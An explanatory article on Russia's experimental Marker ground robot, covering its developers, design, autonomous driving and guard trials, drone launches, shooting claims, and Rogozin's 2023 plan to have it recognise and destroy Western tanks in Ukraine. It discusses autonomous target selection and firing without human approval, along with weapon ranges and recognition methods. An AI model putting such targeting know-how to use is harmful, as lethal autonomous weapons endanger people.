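# The Marker: Russia's experimental ground robot and the dispute over its autonomy

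## What the Marker is and who built it

The Marker is an experimental Russian unmanned ground vehicle that weighs about three tons. A remote operator, its own software or both together can drive it. The robotics company Android Technics developed it from 2018 with the Advanced Research Foundation, the Russian state body that funds high-risk military research. The programme produced five vehicles, some on tracks and some on wheels, with mounts for machine guns, grenade launchers, missiles, cameras and small drones. Its builders meant it for testing technologies that later vehicles might use.

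The Marker was built for experiments but became better known as a weapon. In early 2023 the politician Dmitry Rogozin announced that four Markers had arrived in eastern Ukraine and promised to use them against Western tanks. Much of the disagreement about the robot comes from the difference between these two purposes.

### The foundation and the company

On 16 October 2012, President Vladimir Putin signed the law creating the Advanced Research Foundation, which sponsored the Marker. JD Supra's *CIS Legal Update* (2013) traces the idea to his predecessor, Dmitry Medvedev, who observed in 2010 that Russia had no effective counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The government funds the foundation directly and owns the intellectual property it produces. RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012) gave the foundation's planned size as about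 100 staff managing some 150 projects, and credited Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, with driving its creation. Rogozin, who later advertised the Marker as a tank destroyer, became the first chairman of the foundation's board.

The foundation has no procurement powers. Its deputy head, Vitaly Davydov, said in DFNC's *Combat Robot "Marker" to be Completed in 2021* (2020) that it proves what a technology can do, and that government customers such as the Defence Ministry then decide whether to order anything. Within the foundation, the Marker belonged to the National Center for the Development of Technologies and Basic Elements of Robotics, which Oleg Martyanov headed in 2020. According to Way's *In Russia started testing the Marker UGV* (2019), the foundation had earlier worked with the Degtyarev arms plant on another ground robot, the Nerekhta.

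Android Technics manufactures the Marker. English-language reports sometimes call the company an "NGO", a mistranslation of the Russian abbreviation NPO, which stands for "research and production association". Before the Marker, it was known for FEDOR, a humanoid robot that travelled to the International Space Station in 2019. It also makes brushless electric motors, which the Russian state news agency TASS (2022) listed alongside the Marker among the company's exhibits at an arms fair. Yevgeny Dudorov, the executive director of Android Technics, has been the programme's most frequent spokesman since 2022.

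Accounts differ on whose idea the vehicle was. Android Technics' *Marker*, the company's project page, calls it an "initiative development", which suggests the firm began the work on its own initiative. Army Technology, a trade publication, says the foundation commissioned it, and TASS regularly describes a joint project. The foundation's officials set the tests and announced the results for years, which fits a commission or a partnership better than a private venture.

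Other institutes supplied much of the software. In TASS's *Russia to use Marker advanced platform to create robots for security*, Arkady Petrosov, the project's head at the robotics centre, credited the autonomous driving and object recognition to teams at the Southern Federal University, the state aviation-systems institute GosNIIAS, and a design bureau for computing systems.

### From the first video to "Marker-2"

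Work began in March 2018, according to Army Technology. The public first saw the vehicle in a video in early February 2019. Rovery (2019) reported on the video for the defence publisher Janes. That July the foundation's chief executive, Andrei Grigoriev, told TASS that specialists had assembled two tracked prototypes and were testing them.

Android Technics presented a larger tracked version at a robotics test site in Magnitogorsk in October 2019, and Rovery (2019) described it in a second Janes report that December. Some reference works date the Marker itself from this presentation, which is eight months too late. The next stage brought a new undercarriage and the first wheeled vehicles. TASS's *Russia to conduct final tests on Marker combat robot in 2021* (2020) reported that Martyanov had scheduled the last round of tests for 2021. The developers kept to that schedule, and the year ended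 with a patrol experiment at a spaceport and a cross-country drive by a group of four vehicles.

The research phase ended in January 2022, when Dudorov told RIA Novosti, "We have completed the work on the Marker." Popular Science's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* reported this as the close of the project, while The Defense Post's *Russia Upgrades ‘Marker’ Ground Combat Robot* interpreted the same announcement as news of an upgrade. The first reading is stronger, since the group drive of December 2021 was part of the acceptance tests, which a customer uses to check finished work before taking delivery.

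Development of some kind nevertheless continued. According to a news item of 28 September 2022 in Deagel's *Marker*, an entry in a military equipment database, a "Marker-2" would take on tasks arising from the war in Ukraine. The item gives no specifications, and the database lists "Marker-2" as another name for the Marker, so it is unclear whether anyone planned a new vehicle or only new tasks for the old one. In May 2023 Dudorov told TASS that his engineers were still fine-tuning weapons on the platform.

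In 2019 an unnamed source told RIA Novosti that the Marker would enter service by 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Russian Military to get Combat Robots by 2025* (2019). But in January 2025, www1.ru (2025) reported that serial production of an improved, missile-armed version was still only planned, citing a military commentator who relied on an unnamed informant.

### The vehicle

C4ISRNET (2019), a US defence-technology outlet, described the first Marker as between a large bomb-disposal robot and a small car in size. It had tracks and a slightly sloped front plate, and carried a remotely operated weapons station with a Kalashnikov machine gun on one side and two anti-tank weapons on the other. The October 2019 version has a longer body with five roadwheels on each side, the engine at the front and a large payload bay at the rear. Rovery thought the extra size might be for heavier guns.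 The bay can hold a module that launches a group of small reconnaissance drones. The wheeled version has a hybrid drive.

Published performance figures come from the developers or from unnamed sources in Russian industry, and they do not agree. MilitaryLeak's *Russian Marker Experimental UGV Autonomously Runs 30 km Over Rugged Terrain* (2021) gives one set of endurance figures from the foundation's press department. TASS's *Cutting-edge Marker robot patrols Vostochny spaceport in Russia’s Far East* (October 2021) gives a longer endurance for the wheeled vehicle, also from the press department. Army Recognition's *Russian Marker combat anti-tank robots UGVs arrive in Ukraine* (2023) gives a third set of figures, from the Russian defence industry.

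| Property | Claimed figure | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 70 km/h on tracks, 80 km/h on wheels | Army Recognition |
| Range | up to 500 km | Martyanov, in TASS, June 2020 |
| Range | 1,000 km | Russian industry, in Army Recognition |
| Endurance | 48 hours on roads, up to 24 on rough ground | the foundation, in MilitaryLeak |
| Endurance | 60 hours | Russian industry, in Army Recognition |
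| Endurance | up to three days (wheeled, hybrid drive) | the foundation, in TASS |

Some of the spread may reflect different versions and terrain. The figures also cannot all describe one journey. A vehicle that covers 1,000 km in 60 hours averages about 17 km/h, so the long endurance times must include slow patrolling or standing still. The speeds of 70 and 80 km/h are for highways, according to www1.ru. The developers reported slower travel across country. According to the foundation's statement in Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle*, a wheeled prototype took an hour and a half to cover 30 km of snow-covered forest-steppe, an average of 20 km/h.

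The Marker uses what its developers call a modular multispectral vision system. Cameras record visible and infrared light, and neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples, pick out obstacles and targets in the images. The Janes reports also list a laser rangefinder and a sensor that warns when an enemy laser is pointing at the vehicle, though in the first report Rovery called this equipment only likely. Martyanov's centre said that the Marker has a full picture of its surroundings out to a little over 100 metres. That range is enough for steering around a tree or a ditch but far shorter than the distances at which tanks fight.

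The turret is the most unusual part of the design because its sight and weapons turn separately, whereas on an ordinary tank they turn together. Alexei Bogdanov, the chief designer, explained in TASS's *Russia's advanced combat robot can simultaneously strike targets with various weapons* that the Marker's optical unit sits in the middle on its own drives, while separate drives move the weapon mounts on its left and right. The sight can therefore keep following one object while the two weapons point elsewhere, even at two different targets. The module has six axes of rotation in all. It also turns fast, though sources differ on the speed. Martyanov's centre gives "several hundreds of degrees per second", a RIA Novosti report translated in Unmanned Airspace's *Russia "has developed autonomous C-UAS networked capability integrated with UGV"* gives 350, and Army Technology gives 540. At 350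 degrees per second, a full turn takes about a second, which is useful mostly against small drones.

The sources point to five vehicles. Davydov announced a demonstrator of five platforms in 2020, and Army Technology lists two tracked and three wheeled vehicles. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military robotics at the US research organisation CNA, wrote in an early 2023 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that there were "apparently" five. The four that Rogozin announced in Ukraine would have been most of the fleet.

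Bendett lists four configurations:

- **Reconnaissance**, with a tethered drone, which hovers on a cable from the vehicle. The cable supplies power and replaces the radio link that an enemy could jam.
- **Combat**, with machine guns, automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank missiles or attack drones.
- **Guard**, with visible-light and infrared sensors for patrolling closed sites.
- **Logistics**, for carrying cargo and possibly evacuating the wounded.

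Other accounts, including Rogozin's, mention only the reconnaissance and combat configurations. The difference matters little, because each configuration is a set of equipment on a common vehicle, and a crew could in principle swap one for another.

### What it means to be a testbed

From the start, Grigoriev described the Marker as a testbed, built to show whether techniques work. Unlike an army vehicle, a testbed does not have to survive hits, run on the army's supplies, return to service after repair or exist in large numbers. In 2019 he called the Marker primarily an experimental platform for autonomous control, artificial vision, navigation and cooperation between robots. In TASS's *Marker robotic platform to be updated for testing*, he called it a "concept" for trying out the third, fourth and fifth generations of combat-robot technology, when even the second was still being designed,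 and said the Defence Ministry would develop the actual machines. Chatham House, the British think tank, also lists the Marker as a research and test concept in its table of Russian ground robots, which labels several others "combat" vehicles.

Press reports have blurred what the Defence Ministry was to receive. The TASS article on the final tests opens by reporting that the robot itself would go to the ministry, but it quotes Martyanov as promising only "the results of our work".

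Much of the research programme stems from the short range of remote control. Martyanov told TASS in 2020 that an operator could control such robots from no more than 2 to 5 km away, while the Marker could travel up to 500 km. It had to find its own way to use most of that range. The aim was a vehicle that would carry out a task far from its operator, changing its route as it went and sending up a drone to look ahead.

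The Marker's developers said that its artificial intelligence, machine vision and swarm control could be "scaled up to the level of the Armata tank, up to 50 tons", Bendett reports in his article for the Modern War Institute. The Armata is Russia's newest tank design. Software and sensors are easier to move from one chassis to another than an engine or a suspension. But a vehicle some seventeen times as heavy brakes, turns and sinks into soft ground differently, so its driving software would need new tuning and trials. All five vehicles the programme built are in the three-ton class, so the claim remains a forecast.

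### Who decides to fire

The Marker's autonomy depends on which decisions people keep. Suppose an operator sends an armed robot to a hill where there is an enemy vehicle.

Under *remote control*, the operator steers the robot up the slope by radio or cable, finds the vehicle in the camera picture, aims and fires. With a *human in the loop*, the robot may choose its own path up the hill, find the vehicle and aim at it, but it fires only if a person approves that shot. With a *human on the loop*, the robot selects the vehicle as a target and fires without waiting for approval, but a person supervises and can stop it.

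A C4ISRNET article on the Marker distinguishes having a human in the loop from having one on the loop by whether the person must approve a shot beforehand. With a human in the loop, the robot can't fire until the person approves, while with a human on the loop, it can fire unless the person intervenes. The difference is greatest when the radio link fails. A robot that needs permission then holds its fire, but a supervised robot carries on with nobody able to stop it, unless it is programmed to break off.

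A single robot can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), a study for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, found that Russian planners expected autonomy to develop gradually and at different rates for movement, observation and combat, and had not decided exactly how much of it they wanted. A robot may therefore drive entirely by itself but still need a human to shoot. In the Marker's first video, a soldier aimed a rifle and the turret followed the rifle's sight, so the soldier chose the target. Russian reports that call the Marker "fully autonomous" are usually describing its driving.

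The developers describe the Marker as a research platform that can already drive, patrol and aim by itself. In 2023, Rogozin presented it as a combat robot that would recognise and destroy the tanks Western countries were sending to Ukraine. Outside analysts, including Bendett in Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, say there are only a handful of test vehicles, which have limited autonomy and have only been through controlled trials.

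## The developers' case: what the Marker did in trials

The developers base their case on trials they ran between 2019 and 2023, mostly in the Chelyabinsk region of the southern Urals. If their reports are right, the Marker can cross rough country without a driver, launch a group of small drones, patrol a guarded site and shoot faster than a soldier. The foundation and Android Technics released nearly all the results as short statements, without the logs or scores an outsider would need to check them.

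### Driving

Two tracked prototypes began the first stage of testing on 9 July 2019. Overt Defense's *Russia Reveals Updated Marker Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2019) reports that they had finished a set of trials at the Magnitogorsk test site by 25 July, and that during this stage the vehicle found its own way through urban settings and over rough ground.

In October the developers announced that the Marker had driven itself through urban terrain. Bendett explained why this mattered in C4ISRNET's *Russia's robotic scout is a testbed for autonomy* (2019). When the Russian military tested the Uran-9, a larger combat robot, in a "semi-urban" area in 2018, operators had to stay within several hundred metres of it. Buildings weaken radio signals, so a robot that steers itself between them can keep going where remote control tends to fail. Army Technology places that month's demonstration of results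 at Magnitogorsk, so the "urban terrain" was probably part of the test site. The C4ISRNET report gives no details of the distance, speed, course, or presence of people or traffic, so it is hard to tell how difficult the test was.

On 30 December 2020 the foundation announced that a wheeled prototype had crossed 30 km of snow-covered forest and steppe in the Chelyabinsk region in an hour and a half. According to the statement in DefenseMirror's *Russia Tests Modular Unmanned Ground Vehicle Prototype* (2020), the software planned a route and changed it when trees, slopes, ravines or bushes got in the way. The terrain was difficult for a driverless vehicle because dense trees disturb satellite positioning and snow on the ground changes the shapes a vehicle can use to work out its location.

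Reports of the announcement differ on how much the vehicle had to work out. DefenseMirror reported that the operators gave it the coordinates of its destination. Army Recognition's *Russian Marker UGV autonomously runs 30 km over rugged terrain* says the control system "received the plan of the route", while Defence Blog describes "a route assignment with the coordinates of a given point". Given only a destination, the software would have to find its own way across 30 km of country with sensors that reach a little over 100 metres, and it might drive into a dead end. If people had already planned the route on a map, the software would only have to steer around obstacles the map left out. The foundation did not say whether anyone had driven the route beforehand, how often a person took over, or how many attempts the team made.

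The foundation had set 50, 100 and 200 km as its next distances. It later reported that the Marker had covered 100 km in fully autonomous mode in the summer of 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts*. At 20 km/h, the speed of the winter drive, that would take five hours. A run of this length is better evidence than a short demonstration because the vehicle has more chances to get stuck, but the number of attempts also matters. If a vehicle needed rescuing once every 100 km on average, and its failures came at random, it would finish a 100 km run unaided more than a third of the time. A developer who made three attempts with such a vehicle and announced the best one would usually have a success to report.

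The last driving trial was the acceptance run of December 2021, again in the Chelyabinsk region. Army Technology reports that the four Markers followed a designated route and reached their destination. According to Popular Science, Dudorov told RIA Novosti that the most important technology the project had worked out was "autonomous group interaction of ground-based robotic devices". The developers did not explain how the four vehicles interacted. Each may have planned its own path and shared what it found with the others, or three may have followed a leader, which is much easier because the followers can reuse a path the leader has shown to be passable.

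### How such a vehicle drives itself

GosNIIAS, the aviation-systems institute that worked on the Marker's autonomy, has published some of its methods. Boris Vishnyakov, a deputy department head there, told TASS that his colleagues had developed software modules for object recognition, depth calculation, self-location, path building and measuring "passability", among others. Army Recognition carried the interview in an article on the Marker. Most of these components also appear in two papers by his team. *Semantic Scene Understanding for the Autonomous Platform* (Vishnyakov, Blokhinov and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-sized test vehicle with cameras and laser scanners on every side, and *Real-Time Semantic SLAM with DCNN-Based Feature Point Detection* (Vishnyakov, Sgibnev and colleagues, 2021) adds a faster way of mapping. The papers are a guide to the method, but neither names the Marker,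 and its exact equipment may differ.

A vehicle of this kind drives itself in five steps:

1. **Destination.** An operator enters the coordinates of the end point, and perhaps some points along the way.
2. **Location.** One neural network picks out distinctive points in the camera pictures, and another finds the same points in the next pictures. From the way the points shift, the software calculates how far the vehicle has moved and turned. It builds a map of the surroundings as it goes.
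3. **Distance.** Two cameras side by side record the same object in slightly different positions. The nearer the object, the larger the difference, so the software can work out how far away everything in the picture is.
4. **Labels.** Another network assigns every pixel to one of 14 classes. These include hard ground, soft ground, water, people, vehicles, passable vegetation and impassable vegetation.
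5. **Path.** The software combines distances and labels into a map of where the vehicle can go, and chooses a path across it. As new pictures come in, it updates the map and corrects the path.

The labels matter most away from roads. Tall grass and a low wall can have the same shape in a map made only of distances, so a vehicle relying on such a map would stop for both. Once the software has labelled the grass as passable, the vehicle can drive through it.

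The 2021 system processed about seven pairs of pictures a second and recalculated the full distance map once or twice a second. At 20 km/h, a vehicle moves about 80 cm between pairs of pictures and 3 to 6 metres between distance maps. That is quick enough to avoid a tree visible from 30 metres away, but it leaves less room to avoid a ditch that comes into view only at the last moment.

For each class, the team compared the area the network labelled with the correct area. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined extent, averaged over the classes. The network they chose scored 85% on photographs of real countryside, and a change in 2021 raised the accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. These are good results for software that has to run in real time on board. However, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the score measures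 how the network handles terrain similar to what it has already learned. It also cannot be converted into failures per kilometre, because the cameras record the same ditch many times as the vehicle approaches, and a mistake in one picture may not matter if the next is right.

In 2020 Vishnyakov and colleagues still called driving in open country "a challenging problem". Most driving software depends on road maps, and detectors trained on city streets are suited to people standing or walking in plain view. The team's early detector missed people in difficult cases, so they made new training pictures by covering human figures with bushes and high grass.

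### Drones: a group or a swarm

On 17 October 2019, the developers tested the module that launches small drones from the Marker's rear bay. According to Rovery (2019), the drones can carry out tasks "individually or together as a group". In a demonstration that year, the Marker moved in formation with 15 quadcopters, Popular Science reports.

Drones form a swarm when they exchange information and divide the work among themselves. Displays of several drones flying at once are often mistaken for swarms, but each drone may have its own operator or follow a preprogrammed path, as in light shows. If one of four drones searching a wood crashes, the other three in a swarm split up its share without waiting for an operator, whereas drones following programmed paths would leave that quarter unsearched.

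The evidence for the Marker shows a group of drones but does not establish that they were a swarm. A launch proves that the module works, but 15 quadcopters can keep formation by following programmed paths. The developers published nothing about drones reassigning tasks after a loss or sharing what their cameras found, which would point to a swarm. Bendett described the Marker as Russia's most visible project involving "swarm development", which fairly describes the programme's aim.

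Davydov, the foundation's deputy head, also said that the Marker would optionally carry "kamikaze" drones, which destroy a target by crashing into it, and that their design and testing would finish around 2021, according to Army Recognition. The October 2019 test used only reconnaissance drones.

### Guard duty at the Vostochny spaceport

A wheeled Marker began trials on 8 October 2021 at Vostochny, a spaceport in the Russian Far East, and on 21 October the foundation told TASS that they were over. The robot had followed a designated patrol route by itself, driving around obstacles and checking the power lines and the perimeter. Android Technics said the trials lasted ten days and ended in "a report and a plan to adjust the system", according to Army Recognition. The engineers had evidently found things to change, but the company did not say what.

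The foundation called the patrol "fully autonomous". Rogozin, who by then headed the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said the robot had worked in both remote-controlled and autonomous modes, TASS reported. Both statements can be true if operators drove the robot some of the time and let it patrol alone for the rest. Neither the foundation nor the company published how much of the ten days the robot spent in each mode.

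The company also described what a guard robot would do about intruders, partly in TASS's *Marker robot to combat drones*. The developers had tested only some of the functions they talked about that month:

| Function | Status in October 2021 |
|---|---|
| Driving a set patrol route and avoiding obstacles | Tested |
| Checking the perimeter and power lines | Tested |
| Identifying buildings and other installations | Tested |
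| Working with the site's security guards | Tested |
| Telling staff from intruders | Planned, once a staff database existed |
| Warning an intruder aloud and alerting the response team | Planned |
| Following and intercepting an intruder's vehicle | Planned |
| Stopping drones by jamming, with nets or with suicide drones | Under consideration |

The two halves of the table differ widely. The Marker could not yet do a guard's main job, which is to notice people who should not be there. The company said that engineers would first have to enter all personnel in a database and teach the robot to work in "friend-or-foe" mode. Here that seems to mean recognising people on a staff list, probably from camera images, though in military aviation the phrase usually refers to a coded radio signal with which an aircraft identifies itself. Checking people against a list suits a closed site, where the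 operators can treat anyone not on it as an intruder.

Later accounts described some of these plans as existing abilities. Army Technology's profile describes the Marker as using "electronic pulses and suicide drones" against hostile drones, although the company had told TASS only that it was considering such options. Petrosov, the project's head at the robotics centre, was more careful. He told TASS that the results "lay the basis for creating advanced robotic vehicles" to guard state facilities, which suggests that later machines would do the guarding.

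### Aiming, voice commands and shooting

In the February 2019 video, the robot's turret followed a soldier's rifle sight. The foundation said the robot was designed to work "in pair with a fighter", taking its targets from his weapon. Because the soldier and the robot are in different places, the robot's computer needs the distance to the target as well as the angle of the rifle to aim correctly. According to Army Recognition, the robot would shoot only after the soldier had validated the target, but it could operate autonomously "if programmed to do so".

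The developers held shooting tests that August at a Central Military District training ground in Chelyabinsk, where the Marker tracked targets by itself and hit them, according to Army Technology. Army Recognition reports that soldiers from the same district also operated it in an exercise at the Chebarkul range, possibly on the same occasion. The published result does not make clear whether the Marker found its own targets or only tracked ones that somebody had marked. Finding targets is harder, because the robot has to pick them out from everything else in view, while tracking only requires the software to keep the gun on a marked object.

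Voice control was meant to make giving orders easier. Operators originally controlled the robots from a tablet computer, which takes up a soldier's hands and eyes. In June 2020 Martyanov, who headed the robotics centre, said his team was testing spoken orders on the Marker so that soldiers could command it much as they command each other, according to Army Recognition's *Russia conducts tests to control by voice Marker UGV Unmanned Ground Vehicle*. "The Marker is learning to understand the received command and act, like a human," he said in Defence Blog (2020). He was describing work in progress and gave no measure of how well the system worked, such as how many commands the robot knew, how often it misheard them, or whether it could pick out a voice over engine noise and gunfire.

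The developers' most striking claim, which goes back at least to the summer of 2020, is that the Marker shoots better than a person. The National Interest's *Russia to Hold Firing Tests of Its Combat Robot* (2020) reported that the Marker had hit targets faster and more accurately than professional shooters. It had fired a sporting rifle in selective-fire tests, and had hit flying discs and small drones. It could also supposedly tell armed people from unarmed ones and fire only at those who posed a threat. In TASS's *Russia's top brass to hold firing tests of latest combat robot* (2020), Grigoriev, the foundation's chief executive, announced further driving and firing tests with Defence Ministry units for that August. Army Technology's chronology lists no firing result for that month, only an arms fair where one Marker was on display and another showed "elements of autonomous movement".

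Dudorov repeated the claim in August 2023, according to www1.ru (2023). He said that the Marker had carried out the exercises of a motorised rifle squad, recognising the targets automatically and hitting them much faster and more accurately than a human shooter. The robot used a module with small arms and a grenade launcher on fast, gearless drives. A gearless motor turns the mount directly, which removes the slight looseness between gear teeth and lets the gun stop exactly where the software points it.

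The claim is believable for targets that stand out clearly. A powered mount does not tire, and it can turn to a new target faster than a soldier can shift his aim. But the report does not include scores, distances or the number of shooters. It is also unclear whether the soldiers and the robot used the same weapons, and whether the targets moved or were partly hidden. If the soldiers fired hand-held rifles while the robot fired from a three-ton vehicle, the result would partly reflect the steadiness of the robot's mount.

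It is also unclear who approved the shots. www1.ru says the operator takes part only in "making a decision on the task". This could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person starts the exercise and the robot does the rest. The second arrangement would be a large step from the one in the 2019 video.

A rifle-range test can measure little beyond speed and accuracy, because every target is meant to be hit. Elsewhere, a shooter also has to decide what not to shoot. In 2020 the developers said the Marker could already do this, but three years later, according to www1.ru, its engineers were still working on the "selectivity" of its shooting.

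## Rogozin's case: a robot to destroy tanks in Ukraine

Dmitry Rogozin held no government post when he began promoting the Marker as a weapon in January 2023, having lost his job as head of the space agency Roscosmos the previous July. By then he led the "Tsar's Wolves", a volunteer group that, according to Popular Science, aims to improve the Russian forces' technology. The group, rather than the army, was to test the Marker in eastern Ukraine, as Bendett notes in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, a survey of Russian ground robots up to May 2024.

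Volunteers could not normally expect to borrow most of a state research fleet, but Rogozin had helped to found the Advanced Research Foundation, which sponsored the Marker. Bendett, writing for the Modern War Institute, suspected that "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" was the reason the Marker reached the Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where it was to be tested, before larger Russian robots.

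### How the Marker became a tank destroyer

Rogozin first announced the test on 15 January 2023, according to TASS's *Four Russian combat robots arrive in Donbass, says ex-space chief*. He promised the robot a "baptism of fire" and said it could locate targets about 15 km away, as reported in Army Recognition's *Russia will use Marker combat UGVs to burn Ukrainian Leopard 2*. The United States and Germany did not agree to send Ukraine their main battle tanks, the Abrams and the Leopard 2, until 25 January. The next day Rogozin told RIA Novosti that the Marker would destroy the tanks.

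He also wrote on Telegram that Android Technics and the foundation agreed with him, and that the strike version should be ready to destroy the tanks "along with the crews" by the time they arrived, according to The Debrief's *Russia Wants To Use Robotic Tanks To Combat Advanced Western Armor*. The plan for a field test therefore predated the plan to destroy Western tanks, which Rogozin added within a day of the news about them.

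On 31 January Rogozin said that Yevgeny Dudorov, the head of Android Technics, had reported four Markers loaded for shipment. On 2 February he announced their arrival. His video shows two vehicles coming off trucks, so only his and the company's statements support the figure of four. Bendett had expected three, according to The Debrief. Rogozin added that specialists were starting to load target images and install "powerful anti-tank armament". The robots had evidently reached the Donbas without their main weapons, and were to go to a training ground before any combat.

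### The target catalogue

Rogozin's central claim was that the Marker would find and hit tanks by itself. He told RIA Novosti that its control system held an electronic catalogue of targets, with visible-light and infrared images. Once deliveries of Abrams and Leopard tanks began, the robot would receive images of them and could detect and hit them automatically with guided missiles. Army Recognition reported that if several targets appeared, the robot would choose the most important one and a suitable weapon. Taken literally, these claims describe a robot that fires without a person's approval.

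Such a weapon would be militarily useful. A robot that recognises its own targets can keep fighting when jamming cuts its radio link. In May 2023, TASS reported Dudorov's argument that the robot would also save lives, because it could work close to the enemy while soldiers stayed back, and return fire would destroy only equipment. Western tanks would be easier to identify as hostile than Soviet designs. Only Ukraine was going to have Leopards and Abrams, so apart from captured vehicles, the robot would only need to recognise the type. That would not be enough for a T-72, because both armies use tanks of Soviet design.

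Image recognition of this kind usually relies on a neural network. Engineers show the network many pictures labeled with the correct answer, such as "Leopard 2" or "truck", and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until it makes few mistakes. When the network receives a new picture, it marks each vehicle it finds and gives it a label and a score. The software reports a target if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the robot miss fewer tanks but produces more false alarms.

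Engineers can add a new type of tank in two ways. They can retrain the network on pictures of it, possibly thousands. Or they can use a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers describing the vehicle's appearance, and compare that list with lists made from stored reference pictures. The second method fits Rogozin's word "catalogue" and would allow quick additions, but he did not say which method the Marker used.

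Both methods depend on varied pictures. Publicity photographs show a Leopard in full view in daylight, but in battle it may be side-on behind a hedge, under a camouflage net, covered in mud or half hidden by smoke. Infrared images vary even more, since a tank that has just driven has a hot engine deck and warm tracks, while one that has stood overnight may be nearly as cold as the ground. A network trained only on easy views may fail on the others. Russian engineers could find photographs of Leopards far more easily than infrared images of them.

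Distance also makes the task harder. A Leopard 2 is about 3.7 m wide from the front. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 5-degree field of view, it would span around 54 pixels at 1,500 m but only 16 at 5 km. Sixteen pixels may be enough to notice a vehicle but leave little detail for telling a tank from a large truck. A stronger lens restores the detail but shows a narrower strip of ground.

Even a small error rate could be serious for a weapon that fires by itself. If the software checked one picture a second, it would check 86,400 a day. If it wrongly reported a tank in one picture out of 10,000, it would report eight or nine tanks a day that were not there. A robot that fired at each of them would use up four missiles in about half a day. Engineers can reduce such errors by requiring the software to detect a tank in several pictures in a row, but this does not help with a burnt-out wreck,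 which looks like a tank in every picture.

Rogozin gave no figures for judging how well the Marker would perform. Bendett wrote for the Modern War Institute that little was known about this phase, "especially about the complexity and efficacy of such data sets". He added that Russian companies had made similar claims about military drones before. The research published by Vishnyakov's team does not provide this information either. The team's driving software puts all vehicles into a single class, whereas Rogozin's plan required telling one kind of tank from another.

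### Rockets and missiles

Rogozin spoke of guided missiles from the beginning, but reports of what the Marker actually carried differ.

| Date of report | Anti-tank weapon | Claimed range | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | four RPG-26 unguided rockets | about 250 m | Army Recognition |
| May 2023, on a test in March | four Kornet guided missiles | 100 to 5,500 m by day, up to 3,500 m at night | TASS |
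| January 2025 | four Kornet missiles of newer types | 8 or 10 km, depending on the type | www1.ru |

The rockets probably belong to an older version of the Marker. According to www1.ru's *Footage Emerges of Tests of the Long-Awaited "Marker" Combat Robot with "Cornet"* (2025), the robot appeared at a test site in 2020 with a heavy machine gun and two RPG-26s. Army Recognition may have been describing similar equipment when it reported the robots' arrival, since Rogozin said the same day that the anti-tank weapons were still to come.

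The missile version did exist. In late March 2023, Rogozin posted a video of a Marker with four missiles, in which a Kornet hits a mock bunker. Army Recognition's *Russia to deploy MARKER UGV with Kornet anti-tank missiles* cites a RIA Novosti report of 31 March on the same weapon. Rogozin told TASS that the robot would go into serial production as soon as tests at a Russian proving ground ended.

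The video shows that the Marker can carry and fire a Kornet. It is weak evidence for automatic tank hunting, because the target was a stationary bunker whose location the crew knew. 19FortyFive's *Russia Has Unmanned 'Armor' That Can Fire Missiles At Tanks* cites Bendett's point that the test took place in an open field. The article also objects that the Marker stood still to fire and would probably have to shoot on the move in combat. This objection is weaker, because crews normally fire such missiles from a halt. A Kornet flies along a laser beam that the launcher must keep on the target until the missile hits, which takes roughly 20 seconds at 5.5 km.

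The difference in range determines whether the robot can survive long enough to shoot. The Russian military expert Viktor Murakhovsky expected Western tanks in Ukraine to fight at less than 1,500 m because of the terrain, according to The Defense Post's *Russia Readying Tank-Killing Robots for Donbas, Claims Former Space Chief*. At 1,500 m, a Marker with RPG-26s would have to drive 1,250 m closer before its rockets were effective. This would take three minutes and 45 seconds at 20 km/h, the average speed of its winter drive in 2020, and about a minute at the tracked version's claimed top speed of 70 km/h. A tank crew can fire several aimed rounds in a minute, and a three-ton vehicle cannot carry enough armour to stop one.

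The robot could instead hide by a road and wait for a tank to come within 250 m, as infantry with the same rockets do. Its ability to drive long distances by itself would then matter only for getting there. The robot would also need a shot at the tank's side or rear. The RPG-26 penetrates about 440 mm of armour, which may be enough there but is unlikely to defeat the front of a modern Western tank. The Kornet is rated at more than 1,000 mm.

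A Marker armed with Kornets could in principle fire from up to 5,500 m away, well beyond the distance at which Murakhovsky expected the tanks to fight. However, woods, villages and folds in the ground limit the robot's view as well as the tank's. Where nothing is visible beyond 1,500 m, the missile's longer range gives no advantage, and whichever side sees the other first is likely to win. Bendett thought the Marker could work as a dug-in missile post that fires when a target comes within range, which would at least give it a chance of seeing the tank first.

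He doubted that it could do much against a real attack, because Western tanks, he wrote, would arrive with infantry and with drones looking for targets like the Marker. The Debrief quotes him calling Rogozin's plan "more PR than a realistic tactic". The Marker would also endanger the soldiers it was meant to protect if they had to go out under fire to recover a damaged one.

The Marker was not yet a cheap robot that could simply be left behind. Only five existed, and Bendett asked what sending four of them to a war could achieve, calling the plan a "public relations stunt". He told Hauptman, in *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine* (2023), that using a proof of concept in this way "raises more questions than answers". Rogozin promised serial production, which would have dealt with this objection if it had happened.

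### A camera on a cable

Rogozin also planned to use the Marker for reconnaissance. It would send up a tethered drone to 150 m, where he said the drone could see 15 to 20 km. His January figure of 15 km for locating targets presumably refers to this drone, since a camera on the vehicle could not see that far over flat ground.

The height is sufficient. Over flat ground, the distance to the horizon is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius and *h* is the height of the camera:

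- From 150 m, √(2 × 6,371,000 m × 150 m) is about 44 km.
- From 2 m, roughly the height of a camera on the vehicle, the result is about 5 km.

At 15 or 20 km, the drone's view is limited by its camera and by obstacles, not by the curve of the Earth. With the camera from the earlier example, a Leopard seen from the front at 15 km is about five pixels wide, too few to identify it. A lens with a 1-degree field of view raises this to about 27 pixels, but the picture then covers a strip only 260 m across, so the operator or the software has to search the landscape piece by piece. Haze and the drone's swaying in the wind blur the picture further.

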